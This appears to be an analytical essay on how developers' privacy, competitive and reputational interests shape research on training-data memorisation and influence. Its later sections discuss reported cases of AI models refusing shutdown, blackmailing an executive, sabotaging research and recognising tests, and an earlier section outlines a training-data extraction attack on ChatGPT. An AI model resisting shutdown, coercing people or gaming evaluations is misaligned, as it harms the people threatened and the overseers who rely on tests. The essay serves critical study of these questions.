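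By this measure Gemma 3 memorised much less than Google's earlier models. But approximate memorisation was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorisation, so a developer that counted only exact matches would report much less memorisation. Approximate matches expose personal data in some cases but not others. A stalker could use an address with "Street" shortened to "St" as easily as the original, but couldn't use a phone number with one wrong digit.

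Google then ran the memorised outputs through an automated detector of personal information and found none. The detector ignores context and often flags harmless text, which makes a result of zero more convincing. But the researchers described their sample only as "a large portion" of the training data, and did not say how many memorised outputs they had checked. If a share p of such outputs contains personal information, the probability of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that a clean result leaves plausible:

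| Memorised outputs checked | Largest plausible share with personal information |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

When a model memorises less, researchers have fewer memorised outputs to check for personal data, unless they enlarge the sample. Google's finding of no personal data in Gemma 3's memorised outputs may therefore partly reflect the small number checked. Google described the rate as "below our detection thresholds", but readers would have needed the number of outputs to work out what those thresholds were.

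Google's earlier reporting gives some reason to trust it here. *Gemma* (2024), the first Gemma report, found no memorised data that Google classed as sensitive, but some that was potentially personal, even after Google had filtered the training set. Google published that less welcome result, so it probably didn't select the later zero from a series of worse results.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says in a footnote that a model memorises attributes that sometimes let it generate its training data, and disclaims any suggestion that the model "contains" a copy of that data. This is a reasonable technical description, and also the one a company would want in a privacy case or a dispute over memorised lyrics. It would not settle a privacy case under the EDPB's approach, because information can relate to a person even when a model stores it in encoded form.

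### What outsiders extracted

Outsiders have looked for the worst cases instead of the average. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. With OpenAI's help, they checked the outputs against its private corpus and confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Of those 604, 46 named people in text other than news reports and 32 gave contact details. The team had picked outputs that looked memorised, so the one-third share is not the rate at which GPT-2 produces memorised text in general.

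*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT emit training text about 150 times as often as in normal use. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about $200. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained personal information memorised from the training data. The European Data Protection Board warns regulators that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

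ChatGPT's 16.9% doesn't show that Google's figure of zero for Gemma 3 is false, because the models differ, and the ChatGPT team was trying to make a model misbehave while the Gemma team was sampling its own corpus. Outsiders can have interests too. Both extraction teams included Google researchers, and their most embarrassing results were about a competitor's models.

The outsiders' method also needs checking, because a model can produce a correct string that it never saw. Someone who knows a person's name, employer and the employer's usual format can guess the person's email address, and so can a model. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this by comparing training passages with similar passages that were not in the training data. They turn the comparison into a p-value:

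p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of comparison passages, and k is the number of those that the model is at least as likely to produce as the passage under test. With 999 comparison passages and k = 4, p is 0.005. A passage the model had never seen would rank that high at most 0.5% of the time, provided the comparison passages are similar to it.

The correction can be large for short strings. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is open, correctly produced 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia passages in its training data, and 1.84% from passages outside it, about a quarter of that rate. They tested Wikipedia and books, not personal records, but phone numbers and email addresses are short too, so a claim to have extracted them from a model needs the same kind of comparison. A correct guess may still harm the person, though it doesn't show that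 the model learned from their record.

The same work shows that a failed extraction does not rule out memorisation. For some book passages, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right continuation a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, which was still too high to explain without memorisation. Nobody could extract such a passage by sampling, but someone who already had the text could detect that the model had learned it. A medical record memorised in this way would raise a difficult question for regulators, because it would have affected the model even though a stranger could not recover it. A developer's report that "we could not extract it" leaves open whether the record affected the model.

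### Separating duty from interest

Developers have a good case for withholding the text of personal records. Cheng and colleagues suggest returning the title or source of an influential document instead, which would address some of the privacy concerns, though not those raised by the neighbour's post. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026), a paper on predicting the effect of adding or removing groups of training documents, advises caution about publishing raw influential examples. It adds that detailed tables of scores can help outsiders work out what was in a corpus. Min and colleagues work for a company, but their main tests used a small model and text from the public web archive Common Crawl, so they had less to hide than the developer of a commercial chatbot.

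Min and colleagues also recommend reporting uncertainty, failures and negative controls (comparisons in which no effect should appear). Their own paper shows that this can be done without exposing anyone's personal data. They give the correlation between predicted and actual results after retraining, and how much it varied across three training runs. They also report that article-like pages in the corpus helped with science questions, while notices and FAQs did not.

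A reader can use the same division to judge what a developer has left out:

| Missing from the publication | Could protecting people explain it? |
|---|---|
| Text of a personal record | Yes |
| Links to sources, or a score for every document | Often |
| Number of passages tested and memorised | No |
| Overall rate of personal data, with a margin of error | No |
| Definition of "personal data" | No |

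OpenAI's new privacy filter masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, it "significantly reduces" the private information used in training, but the *Backgrounder* gives no percentage. The share of names that the filter misses would be much more informative, and publishing it would not identify anyone.

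Developers can also limit one record's influence in advance, through a technique called differential privacy, which the EDPB recommends that regulators look for. It adds carefully calibrated noise during training, so that for any set of possible outcomes:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including the record can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. The guarantee weakens if the same person appears in many records, and the noise usually makes the model less capable, so a developer may have honest reasons not to use differential privacy. But a developer that says it did use it can publish ε and δ without showing any training text, so privacy is no reason to withhold them.

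Statistics can occasionally identify people. If a developer reported that its model had memorised one of the two patient letters from a named village clinic, local people might guess whose it was. The developer could combine the clinic's figures with those of other clinics, or report only that the count was below ten. It could still publish the total for the whole corpus.

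## Competitive secrecy: data recipes, publication review and contracts with outside reviewers

Few developers publish in any detail how much of their training text is computer code, most likely because a rival could use that information. Privacy and copyright give them little reason to hide it, since the proportion identifies no private person and would not give an author grounds to sue.

### What a data recipe is worth

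A data recipe consists of the sources a developer trains on, the share of each, and the rules for filtering them. Changing the shares alone can make training much faster. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie and colleagues at Google and Stanford used a small model of 280 million parameters to choose new proportions for the Pile, an open collection of many kinds of text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on those proportions needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of one trained on the original mixture. If the original run had cost $100 million, the better recipe would have reached the same accuracy for about $38 million. A company that has already tuned its mixture would probably save less.

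Developers find many of these improvements through ablations, and a lot of the attempts presumably fail. Suppose a company runs 100 ablations, about as many as a Meta engineer mentioned, at $200,000 each, and finds three useful changes. It has spent $20 million, and a rival who reads the results can copy all three for free. The rival also learns from the 97 failures what isn't worth trying. Trade-secret law is little help, because it protects a recipe only while it stays secret.

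We would therefore expect developers to publish their methods, which bring prestige and help with recruitment, and to demonstrate them on open or outdated data, but to withhold results about which parts of their current data mixture matter most.

Competitive secrecy distorts the published record differently from legal risk. A company worried about a copyright suit wants to hide results showing that books helped and publish results showing that they didn't, while a company worried about rivals has reason to hide both. The results the second company releases should tend to be old, small in scale or of little commercial use, without favouring a particular answer. A reader can believe the number in such a paper and still doubt that it describes the developer's current model.

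### Google's fact-tracing study

The largest published search of this kind by a leading developer fits the prediction, at least on the surface. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind searched a model's whole pretraining corpus for the passages behind its answers to 5,415 factual prompts, such as which country Carleton College is in. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had searched only a small part of the corpus, for fewer than 100 outputs.

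The corpus was the English part of C4, a public collection of cleaned-up web pages that Google researchers had created several years earlier. It has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter model on it, so the study did not use Google's Gemini models or their private training text.

Their method compares the gradient of each passage with the gradient of the answer, after corrections that stop long or unusual passages from dominating the ranking. To test it, they took the ten highest-scoring passages for each answer, trained the finished model for one more step on each passage, and measured how much more probable the answer became. The probability rose by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages found by a keyword search.

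But keyword search was better at finding text that stated the fact. It put such a passage in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the passage the new method ranked most influential was a listing for a recording by an orchestra in Amsterdam. That passage may have strengthened a general association between orchestras and countries, or the score may just be noise. The test can't fully settle this, because adding a passage to a finished model is different from removing it and retraining, which the team lacked the resources to do.

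The main text gives no reason for choosing C4, but there are several good ones. Because C4 is public, the team could release a tool for browsing the influential passages, and other researchers can repeat the work. Its smaller size would also have kept costs down. The stored gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, the 14 trillion tokens Google used to train its largest Gemma 3 model would need about 7,600 terabytes, assuming no text was repeated.

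Researchers with nothing to hide might therefore have chosen C4 as well, so the choice is weak evidence about Google's motives. It matters more for how far the results apply. The study is good evidence that influence methods can work on a corpus of this size, but not that they would work on a commercial model, partly because the study's model got only 32.4% of the facts right.

Xie and colleagues also reported their main result on public data, the Pile, and Min and colleagues mostly used public web text. Anthropic is an exception because it published its study of influence functions and its weapons-filtering ablation, both of which used private text. But neither revealed much of commercial value. The first examined individual passages without ranking whole sources by usefulness, and the second showed rivals how to remove dangerous text but not how to build a stronger model.

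Meta's report on Llama 3.1 is a better counterexample because it gave the data mixture: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. So companies sometimes reveal rough proportions, especially if they release the model's parameters. A rival would still have to find out which sources to use in each category and how changing the proportions would affect the model.

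### Review inside the company

In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed five sources of training data and their shares of the mixture, from 60% for filtered web pages to 3% for Wikipedia. Three years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave no details of how the company had built the dataset, or of the model's size, hardware or training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Authors began suing OpenAI within months, so copyright may also have mattered.

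Google DeepMind reportedly restricts publication through internal review. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which introduced the design that almost all large language models use.

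DeepMind told the Financial Times that it had always been committed to advancing research, and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it still published hundreds of papers a year. That may well be true, but the count doesn't show which papers the reviewers stopped.

A six-month delay makes a finding less current but no less accurate. Withholding unfavourable results is more worrying for readers of attribution research, because it favours a particular answer. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the newspaper also reported researchers' claims that the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. They said it had also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which suggests that reviewers were not simply trying to make Google look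 good. Some work of that kind was still published, including a 2023 attack that extracted training text from ChatGPT, which Google researchers helped to publish.

These accounts all come from one newspaper investigation, and none of them mentions attribution. But a paper showing which text makes Gemini better seems as "strategic" as any.

### What outside reviewers may publish

If the contract allowed it, an outsider with access to the company's data could report what the company's own staff may not. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence".

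In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The two people said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the material companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risks.

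Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the two people said the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

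A company with the right to approve an outside reviewer's report can block a conclusion it doesn't like. If it can only remove details, the conclusion should remain, but readers may lose the evidence they need to check it.

Anthropic's work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how large those cuts can be. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters story, announced that the company was giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It also listed "compute or training information" as the kind of commercially sensitive material that Anthropic could not share with the public.

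Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

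An outside check on an attribution finding would probably look similar. The evaluator might confirm that removing a source changed the model, but be unable to name the source or give the size of the effect. That confirmation is more trustworthy than the developer's word alone. But METR noted that much of the evidence behind the redactions had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's interpretation. Readers do at least know that something is missing, which companies rarely disclose in their own papers.

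An outside evaluator that hopes for another contract also has a reason to please the developer, even if its current contract gives it complete freedom. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

Outside reviewers' access also varies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Without access to the training corpus, even an independent evaluator is in much the same position as any other outsider.

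### How much developers disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, academics Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the companies disclose. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

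The fall is hard to interpret because the team also rewrote many of the questions and assessed a different set of companies. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

Comparisons within 2025 are more reliable, and they suggest that competition doesn't force every company to be secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much a company prioritizes it. That is probably right, but how much a company prioritizes disclosure may depend on what it has to lose. IBM sells to businesses that may want to know where a model's data came from, and it isn't competing to have the most capable model.

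A reader would learn little about the influence of training data even from a perfect score. Twenty of the questions concern training data, including its sources, size, processing and composition, but none covers its effect on the model. The closest question among all 100 is whether the developer measures and discloses the effect of its post-training mitigations, which are safety measures.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the index's questions to the pretraining of 41 model releases. They used ChatGPT to find evidence and propose scores, then checked every answer themselves. Their sample leaves out Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini because it covers only models with public parameters. For 27 of the releases, the developer had published the parameters but little of the data or code. These numbers of releases met the requirements:

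| What the developer disclosed | Releases, out of 27 |
|---|---:|
| Size of the training data | 23 |
| Purpose of each processing method | 14 |
| Processing methods | 10 |
| Details of how it carried them out | 6 |
| How it acquired the data | 5 |
| Shares of different languages | 2 |
| Main public datasets | 1 |
| Shares of different subjects or kinds of text | 0 |

This is close to the predicted pattern. Developers most often disclose the size of the corpus, which is of little use to a rival, and they describe their methods more often than the data itself. Copyright could explain why they don't name datasets, as it apparently did at Meta, but it doesn't explain well why they withhold the shares of different kinds of text. A score of zero doesn't always mean that a developer disclosed nothing, since Llama 3.1's four percentages did not meet the requirement.

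Across three Llama releases, Meta disclosed less and less about its data sources, while its disclosure of processing methods fell and then recovered. Llama 1 met two of the seven requirements on acquiring data, Llama 2 met one and Llama 3.1 met none. Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 met all three requirements on processing, and Llama 2 met none. For Llama 3.1, Meta again explained how it cleaned its text, but it no longer gave the named sources and proportions that it had published for Llama 1.

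The evidence for a general decline in disclosure is less clear. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time. The pairs also come from a selected sample in which the same model families appear repeatedly. Islam and Zaman caution that a lost point does not prove deliberate withholding, since a developer may have failed to state that an earlier description still applied.

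### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's disclosure law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish results about how training data influences a model. Such a requirement could in principle overcome the competitive motive for secrecy, because rivals would have to publish too.

In the European Commission's template for the training data summary required by the EU AI Act, developers are asked to list their main public datasets and the web domains from which they scraped the most content. They must also state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models. They need only give the size of a text corpus as one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They are not asked how much each source contributed to the training mixture, and under the Act the summary should take account of trade secrets.

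The Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. The documentation covers how they obtained and selected the data and why they made their main design choices. A developer might cite an ablation to justify a choice, but the requirement does not oblige it to run one, and the public would not see the documentation.

California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. One point comes close to attribution. It requires developers to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, but not to measure anything. A developer could answer that web pages help its model learn language without having tested whether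 any particular pages did. OpenAI and Anthropic published broad statements, which show how little detail they think the law requires.

Elon Musk's company xAI considered even this too much and sued California at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and unconstitutionally compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not been specific enough about the secrets it would have to reveal. The company plainly had an interest in exaggerating the harm. Still, if xAI believes a list of sources is worth protecting in court, it is unlikely to voluntarily publish an ablation showing which sources matter.

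The summaries required by the EU can still help readers check a published finding against what the developer does. Suppose a company reports that news articles make no measurable difference to its models, but its next summary shows several newspapers among its most heavily scraped sites. The articles may have cost so little to collect that nobody bothered to remove them, but payments to publishers would be harder to reconcile with the finding.

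## Reputation and safety: what gets blamed when a model misbehaves

When a model does something alarming, its developer can blame text that other people wrote, its own training methods, or the test that prompted the behaviour. Suppose an AI assistant threatens an executive during a test. If it got the idea from stories about evil computers, the developer looks unlucky. If the developer accidentally rewarded ruthlessness in training, customers have reason to wonder what else it rewarded. If the test scenario could never happen in a real office, there may be little to fix.

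All of these explanations can be partly true. A model might learn a plot from fiction, keep it because safety training never covered that situation, and act it out only in a test that reads like a thriller. Whoever explains the fault has to choose which cause to emphasise, and concern for reputation can affect that choice even when every statement is honest.

### The passages behind a refusal to shut down

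Anthropic has searched for the outside text directly. Its 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which covers models with up to 52 billion parameters, examines a conversation with an early version of the company's assistant. A user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says that it enjoys living and learning.

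The researchers scored passages of pretraining text for their influence on that answer. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The top passages were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines, which often wanted to survive. But the researchers also highlighted two passages with no AI in them. One describes a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, and the other describes an argument between the organs of a chronically ill person. The researchers thought these shared a theme with the Hal scene, the desire to go on living.

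The smallest model, with 810 million parameters, gave less meaningful results. Its top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one of them was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, describes a useful check. The researchers translated the conversation into Korean and Turkish, then scored the influence of the top ten English passages again. The passages still had influence, especially in the larger models. Shared words can't easily explain that, so the largest model had probably learned something more general from the passages.

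In two other conversations, the assistant played an AI whose goal was to make endless paperclips or gain power over people. The top passages for these conversations were almost all articles about catastrophic AI risks. If those articles did influence the assistant, then warnings about this behaviour helped to cause it.

The researchers concluded that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text. They considered this only weak evidence against the more worrying possibility that it was planning how to achieve a goal. A model might learn to plan from a huge number of passages, none of which would rank among the most influential. Imitation is also the more comfortable explanation for a developer, because the developer can hope to train the model to play a different role.

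The assistant in the study had gone through post-training, but the researchers calculated influence only for the pretrained model. This matters a great deal for assigning blame, because their search could not have identified Anthropic's post-training as the cause of the refusal even if it was. The researchers acknowledge this and add that they searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They also didn't retrain a model without the highest-ranked passages. The study is decent evidence about which pretraining text best matches the refusal, but it can't show how much of the refusal came from pretraining.

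### Three explanations for blackmail

By 2025 Anthropic had to explain a more embarrassing behaviour, blackmail. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known version of the test, in which Claude reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

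In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Other training, such as training to make the model more capable, had affected its behaviour in an unintended way.
- The safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

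They think the gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the blackmail test the model works alone with email tools. They support this explanation with several experiments, some much more informative than others.

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this was because the model had dropped the character that safety training had given it. The result counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic had rewarded bad behaviour, because such rewards should have made the model behave at least as badly under the name Claude. However, the scenario was about sabotaging cancer research, not blackmail, and the misbehaviour rate was still "quite high" when the AI was called Claude. The experiment also doesn't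 show where the bad behaviour came from, and the model could have learned it from the many human blackmailers in crime novels and news reports.

Next, the team tested whether training on different text would change the model's predictions about AI. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Then they trained it on a general set of conversations. They trained a comparison model on the conversations alone. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though they weren't written to resemble the tests.

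Training on more text reduced the blackmail rate further. Over 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including some stories, cut it from more than 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on stories produced the fall from 65% to 19%.

Finally, Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model's answers are scored and it becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. They tested four versions of a small model, three of them trained on constitutional documents. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterwards. All four improved, including the one that had not been trained on the documents, which the researchers take as a sign that Anthropic's post-training had not caused the problem.

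That is the weakest step in the argument. The experiment used only reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless, which the researchers had chosen as the kind most likely to reduce misbehaviour. If Claude 4 had become ruthless because Anthropic rewarded it for finishing difficult tasks by any available means, the experiment could not have revealed this, because it did not include those rewards.

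In the company's shorter public version, Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar run with a scaled-down form of post-training. The misbehaviour rate fell slightly and soon stopped falling. This is good evidence that the safety training was too weak, but because the run again concentrated on safety data, it does not show what the rest of Claude 4's training had done.

The team writes that when they suspect one part of reinforcement learning has caused a fault, they test this by training models with and without that part. They describe no such comparison for the training that made Claude 4 more capable.

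### What a remedy can show about a cause

Without an ablation, the case against science fiction rests largely on the success of the good stories. But other remedies worked too. They tried several on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its misbehaviour over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
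| An AI resists temptation in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the best of the others, using a small fraction of the text. The success of good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, any more than the success of good advice proves that Claude had read too much bad advice. It is more likely that Claude's behaviour in these tests was easy to change, and that many kinds of thoughtful text would have changed it.

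The strength of the evidence depends on how likely good stories would be to help if something else had caused the blackmail. Suppose the probability that they help is 90% if hostile-AI fiction was the cause and 70% if it wasn't. The observed improvement is then only about 1.3 times as likely if the fiction was the cause (0.9 ÷ 0.7), so a reader who initially gave that explanation a 50% chance should now give it about 56%. These figures are guesses, but the results with advice are a good reason not to set the 70% much lower.

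The experiment with stories shows that text in the style of pretraining data can change how a model behaves in these tests, and that the effect can last through later training. So it is plausible that stories in the original corpus also had an effect.

But the new stories were concentrated, and the model was trained on them after the rest of its pretraining, while the old ones were scattered among news, computer code, recipes and everything else. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its corpus, but in one as large as Gemma 3's 14 trillion tokens, the new stories would be one part in a million. A small amount of text may have a large effect at the end of pretraining even if it would have very little when mixed in with the other data.

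Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure which feature of their stories helped. They wrote about 12,000 stories in which the characters show good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the earlier documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team suspects that the psychological content mattered, but thinks any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

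A direct test would be to pretrain two models, one with stories about hostile AI and one without, and then give both the same post-training. That would be very expensive for a model the size of Claude, but outside researchers have run pretraining experiments on the same question with smaller models.

### How "most likely" became "traced"

Anthropic published three versions of its explanation in May 2026, each with a different emphasis. In the technical post, Kutasov and colleagues make their "most likely" claim about science fiction in one sentence of a long discussion. Most of that discussion is about the gaps in safety training and how to fill them.

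The technical post gives three possible explanations. In the public summary, Kutasov and colleagues reduce these to two by combining the two that blame post-training. They conclude that the behaviour came from the pretrained model and that post-training did not discourage it enough. They recommend good stories as part of the remedy but do not name science fiction as the cause.

Anthropic made a bolder claim on X. Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, quotes the company as saying "We believe" the "original source" of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic added that its post-training had made the behaviour neither better nor worse.

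Many people encountered the explanation as a headline. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) combined the statement on X with the sentence about science fiction from the technical post. The Next Web wrote that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, and left out the word "original" when quoting the statement. Without that word, the quotation suggests a single cause, whereas an original source can be the first of several. Later in the article, The Next Web called the explanation plausible but said it was harder to tell whether it was complete.

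Silicon Canals, a news site, went further and presented science fiction as a proven cause. It published a correction on 3 October 2026. The revised article says the research "did not isolate science-fiction novels or online writers" as the cause, and that it gives no factual basis for holding novelists responsible.

The critical essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* describes a similar pattern on social media. Hyperstition is the idea that a story or prediction can help make itself come true. According to the essay, many large accounts shared Anthropic's statement, Elon Musk commented on it, and most of the posts treated it as proof that writing about misaligned AI is the root of misalignment.

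Anthropic chose to put internet text first in the version that was easiest to share, although its experiments provided more evidence about the weakness of its safety training. It isn't responsible for a word that a journalist left out. Readers can judge the researchers' confidence from the technical post, where "most likely" still appears next to the claim.

### Who gains from each explanation

Futurism gave the hostile interpretation in the subtitle of Vermes's article, which said that Anthropic "would rather blame the internet than its poor training". Anthropic certainly has reasons to like the explanation, because it makes the fault look inherited from the internet and supports the company's practice of training Claude on a constitution and on stories that illustrate it.

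It also fits an opinion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already expressed. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* points to a January 2026 essay in which he described "doomerism" as both false and self-fulfilling. If frightening predictions about AI make models more dangerous, the people who publish them share the blame, which would be convenient for Anthropic because its critics often make such predictions.

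Some of those critics have an interest in the opposite answer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario in which AI goes badly wrong, considers pretraining a "minority influence" on a model's alignment and thinks post-training matters much more. It may well be right, but a group that publishes vivid accounts of dangerous AI would also prefer to believe that those accounts do little harm.

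Anthropic admitted that its safety training had barely covered models that use tools, although it was releasing models that could use them. This admission was against the company's interest, so it counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was only protecting itself. A company that cared only about its image could have described the new training method and left this out.

The explanation is also legally awkward for Anthropic. Authors who sue AI developers would welcome evidence that fiction has a lasting effect on commercial models, and Anthropic had already settled a lawsuit brought by authors. The phrase "internet text" in the statement on X is legally safer than "science fiction stories" in the technical post, though there is no evidence that lawyers influenced the wording.

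Still, the admission carried fairly little reputational risk, because it came with a solution. According to the public summary by Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But according to a footnote reported by Silicon Canals, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was just above zero (below 1%), and later models may have been pretrained on text about the test. Those models could recognise the test and pass it without having become any more trustworthy.

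Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested, that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that other companies may get different results. They found that training directly on scenarios like the test could hide a problem without fixing it. Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained this way, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

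Each explanation would be welcome to some people and costly to others:

| Explanation | Who would welcome it | Who would find it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's writing | The developer; people who think warnings about AI do harm | Novelists and AI-safety writers; a developer facing copyright claims |
| Gaps in safety training | A developer with a new method to fill them | The team that released the older model |
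| Rewards for capability | Critics who want AI development to slow down | Any developer that depends on those rewards |
| An artificial test | Developers whose models failed it | The researchers who designed it |

A developer would lose the most if a model's misbehavior were traced to rewards for capability. Companies use reinforcement learning to make models better at coding and other valuable work. If that training also made models more willing to blackmail people, the developer might have to choose between a more capable product and a safer one. By contrast, a developer can fill a gap in its safety training by adding data, as Anthropic did.

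This is also the explanation that Anthropic's published experiments examined least. The reason may be innocent, since researchers naturally begin with remedies that are easy to try, and there is no sign that the company hid a result. But the claim that capability training is not to blame deserves the most skepticism, because it has the least evidence behind it and the most money at stake.

### What the blackmail test was for

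An earlier version of the test used an engineer in place of the executive. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* that this version was highly contrived and left the model only two real options, to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Employees who receive bad news at work rarely face such a narrow choice, with the only alternative to accepting it described in their email.

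Kutasov and colleagues partly agree that the scenario affected the result. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. If so, Claude should resort to blackmail less often when the same facts are presented as dull office correspondence, with the affair mentioned among expense claims. Testing this would cost much less than changing the pretraining corpus. A large drop would show that the test's style mattered, but not whether the model had learned its response from fiction about AI or from thrillers about people.

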